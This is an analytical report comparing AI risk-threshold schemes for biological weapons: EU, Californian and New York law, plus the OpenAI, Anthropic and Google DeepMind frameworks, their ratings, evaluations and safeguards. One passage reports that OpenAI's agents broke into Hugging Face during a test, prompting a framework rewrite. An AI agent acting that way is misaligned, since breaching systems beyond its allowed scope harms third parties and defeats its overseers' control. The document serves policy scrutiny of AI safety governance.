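The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess "systemic risks". One way to comply is to sign a voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 and follow it. Developers who sign must always consider whether a model could enable chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents. They must consider whether it could lower the barriers for attackers and whether it could increase the impact they achieve, so the code covers how often attacks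 might happen as well as how bad the worst could be.

Under the code, developers estimate the probability and severity of each harm, in numbers or words, and compare the result with risk tiers that they define themselves. They usually define these tiers by what a model can do, and the code sets no death-toll threshold. If a risk is unacceptable, developers must reduce it before they proceed.

Reversibility is one of several characteristics, along with speed and the potential to cascade, that the code uses to help developers identify systemic risks beyond those on its mandatory list. Biological weapons are already on that list, so developers must assess them whether or not the harm is reversible. The code also sets no stricter limit for permanent harm.

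California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers several ways a model could contribute, including by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. It excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form in public sources.

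California law requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they set and assess their own capability thresholds. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Each violation can cost them up to $1 million. The law doesn't ban them from releasing a model that crosses a threshold.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators originally set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but later amended the law to follow California's definition. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident.

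### OpenAI's High and Critical ratings

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", which means the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The first version, from 2023, had the same financial threshold but referred to "many individuals" instead of thousands. Its definition of catastrophic risk also included existential risk, which the 2025 definition doesn't mention.

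OpenAI tracks a risk closely only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible way for AI to cause the harm, OpenAI must be able to measure the relevant capability, and the harm must be severe. The harm must also be new, meaning people could not have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021. Finally, it must be "instantaneous or irremediable", which means that people would feel it immediately or could not feasibly remedy it.

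Harm can pass this last test by being either immediate or irreversible, which weakens the test as a measure of recoverability. A cyberattack that did enormous damage in one day would pass even if engineers repaired everything within a month. Mirror bacteria would also pass, because nobody could remove them from the environment. The test puts both on the same list without distinguishing temporary from permanent harm, and OpenAI doesn't use recoverability again when it rates a model.

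OpenAI rates a model's biological capability High if it gives novices meaningful help with creating known threats, beyond what they could have found in 2021. The rating is Critical if the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could complete the engineering work without human intervention. High therefore mainly concerns how often attacks happen, while Critical also concerns how severe the worst attack could be. OpenAI associates Critical capability with millions of deaths and few available defences. It must have safeguards in place before releasing a model rated High, and if a model is rated Critical, it must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

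OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company thought the old rules no longer fitted its systems. The changes OpenAI has described so far concern training, monitoring and containment more than the severity of biological harm. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews before each stage of a model's development and release.

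The ratings remained in use. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities Critical, the first time the company had given a model that rating, and required stronger safeguards before release. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers access to another model rated Critical in November. A Critical rating in biology might also lead to restricted access, although a mistake there could be much harder to contain.

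### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it can functionally replace the rare expert talent that limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

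Three weeks later, the company reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, the main reasons were that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the evaluations and had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept the earlier model out of CB-2. Anthropic thought these weaknesses limited Opus 5.5's ability to replace scarce experts.

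Comparing a model with its predecessor is a sensible way to use limited testing time, but it carries over any mistake in the earlier judgement. Modest improvements could also add up. If each of five models were 10% more capable than the last, the fifth would be about 61% more capable than the model that preceded all five. The comparison is safe only if Anthropic also keeps checking models directly against the threshold.

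Anthropic has also changed the CB-2 threshold. Under the earlier wording, a model met it by giving threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, significant help with weapons that could do far more damage than Covid-19. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record, describes a revised definition in which a model must be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. A model that doubled an expert team's chance of success without replacing any of its members might have met the old wording and would probably miss the new one, although Anthropic calls the change a clarification. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August also lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among its policy changes.

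Opus 5.5 has the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic can loosen these restrictions without changing the threshold. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut blocked biology requests by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Organisations can apply for verified access if the safeguards interfere with their legitimate biological research, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026).

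The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closest to the expected-deaths approach. A model reaches the threshold for biological and similar weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add "expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm combines probability with severity, but the framework gives no number for either. The company tests for early warnings before a model reaches the threshold. If a model reaches it, staff must review the case that the model is safe before the company releases it.

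### From a test score to a safeguard

OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development, illustrates how a rating works in practice. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) describes the results OpenAI published with the model on 30 October 2026. GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) as GPT-6 Astra and differs only in which questions it will answer and who may use it.

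One evaluation, developed with the firm Gryphon Scientific, tests knowledge of biological risks. GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions and Astra refused 29.2%. OpenAI scored each model on its most common answer over 32 attempts. Without credit for refusals, GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3% and Astra 63.3%. Since the weights are identical, the 15-point gap presumably reflects refusals rather than a difference in knowledge.

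OpenAI also calculates a second score that counts every refusal as correct, to estimate the capability that safety training may hide. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85.0% on this measure, above the 80% that OpenAI uses as a sign of High capability, while its unadjusted score was just below 80%. With the adjustment, the model passed the High threshold in three of four evaluations, and OpenAI kept its biological rating at High.

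The company then restricted access to approved organisations. Each must show a legitimate purpose in the life sciences, a credible use for the model and control over who can use it. Customers must also have a qualified person review the model's output before it informs experiments, publications or major decisions. Government bodies can apply separately for approved work on biosecurity, health preparedness and biodefence.

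None of these steps requires an estimate of how many people might die. The 80% score is evidence of severe harm only if better answers help novices do better laboratory work, some of those novices attempt an attack, and the pathogen then spreads. The laboratory trial described earlier leaves it uncertain whether better answers improve laboratory work. OpenAI acknowledges that the evaluations measure specific capabilities and don't fully test a model's capacity to cause biological harm.

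The score also can't distinguish between outcomes of very different severity. A model that scored 85% would get the same rating whether countermeasures could limit an epidemic to 10,000 deaths or would fail to stop it from killing 100 million people.

Even the measured part of the rating depends on the test conditions. On the same day, OpenAI corrected one of Astra's biology scores from 61.6% to 59.2% because the evaluator, SecureBio, had let Astra search the web but had not let the comparison models do so. The 2.4-point difference is small, but it could change the result for a model close to a threshold.

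### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Outcome covered | Numerical threshold | Probability | Recoverability | What a rating triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Act and Willis and colleagues | Major harm to civilization, or extinction | None | Estimated where feasible | Recovery measures listed, no score | Emergency planning and an exercise |
| UK register, 2025 | Emergencies affecting the UK | Top class for deaths: over 1,000 | Five classes, over two or five years | Described, no score | Preparation for emergencies |
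| EU code, 2025 | Systemic risks, including biological attacks | None | Developers estimate it | One sign of a systemic risk | More safeguards, or no release, if the risk is unacceptable |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic harm from one incident | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | "Foreseeable and material" | Not considered | A published framework and incident reports |
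| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | As in California | As in California | As in California | Not considered | A published framework and incident reports |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Severe harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | A plausible pathway, no figure | Can help qualify a risk for tracking | High: safeguards before release. Critical: a halt until OpenAI specifies safeguards |
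| Anthropic, 2026 | Known weapons (CB-1) and novel weapons (CB-2) | No death toll | No figure | Not part of either threshold | CB-1: limits on biology requests, with access for vetted users |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Severe harm from biological and similar weapons | None | Part of "expected harm", no figure | Not part of the threshold | A safety review before release |

### Whether the thresholds are too low

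The legal and company thresholds are far below the scale of a civilizational catastrophe. The death of 10% of humanity would mean about 800 million deaths, which is 16 million times the 50 casualties in California's law and 800,000 times the toll of an event that killed 1,000 people. The low thresholds still cover a pandemic of that size, because it would exceed them. If legislators raised the threshold to 800 million, developers could ignore attacks that killed hundreds of thousands.

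Developers need some estimate of severity to decide how reliable their safeguards should be, because safeguards that are adequate against a small attack might be wholly inadequate against a much larger one. Suppose a model would enable one successful attack a year, and its safeguards stop 99% of them. If each attack killed 2,000 people, the safeguards would reduce the expected toll to 20 deaths a year. If each killed 2 billion, the expected toll would still be 20 million a year. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, makes the related complaint that it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

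The main argument for capability thresholds is that they allow action before anyone dies. OpenAI describes its framework as a guide to tracking progress and planning its response as dangerous capabilities emerge. The company can test a model before releasing it, but nobody can observe how deadly a hypothetical attack would be. If release decisions depended on the probability of extinction, a company would have to choose between forecasts that differ a hundredfold. Using test scores avoids that choice but leaves severity mostly unexamined.

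Relying on measurement can also leave out severe risks. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objects that OpenAI's framework applies only to specific, named threats that meet all five criteria. A risk that OpenAI can't yet measure would not qualify for close tracking, however severe it is. OpenAI partly addresses this by placing some of these capabilities in separate research categories and working on ways to assess them, but a company can study a risk for years without having to delay a release.

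*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also suggests that biological misuse may be relatively low-stakes when a company controls access to its model, because people would probably notice small-scale misuse first and the company could then withdraw the model. The argument is reasonable for toxins but much weaker for contagious pathogens, where the first successful attack could start a pandemic that continued after the company withdrew the model.

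Self-assessment weakens all the company schemes. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees them. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Mythos 5.1 itself, although it also used external testers. Both companies earn money from releasing models and can rewrite their own thresholds. The laws in California and New York require developers to publish their rules but let them set the capability thresholds.

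Developers have some good reasons to run the tests themselves. They can examine versions of a model without safeguards, and they may not want to circulate dangerous results widely. Giving a few trusted outsiders the same access would provide a check on the company's judgement without circulating the results widely. This check would be most useful when a model is close to a threshold, where a test setting or a change of wording could decide the rating.

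Competition can also change how a developer responds to a rating. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with Critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. The second release might add little danger if attackers could already get the same help elsewhere. But an attack would be just as deadly, and the second model might reach more people or have weaker safeguards. If several companies followed the same rule, one careless release could lead all of them to loosen their restrictions.

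Companies have a stronger excuse than governments for paying little attention to recovery, because they can control who uses a model but can't store food for a country or keep its power stations staffed. Those are mainly jobs for governments, whose own registers barely rate recoverability. Still, a developer could record whether the weapon in a threat scenario would spread between people, whether existing treatments would work against it and whether it would persist in the environment. CB-2 currently groups all novel weapons together, whether toxins or contagious pathogens.

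OpenAI takes severity into account to a limited extent by prioritizing biological evaluations over chemical ones, because biological threats could be more severe. Its plan for a model with Critical biological capability also includes contributing to pandemic preparedness, which could reduce the death toll if the safeguards failed.
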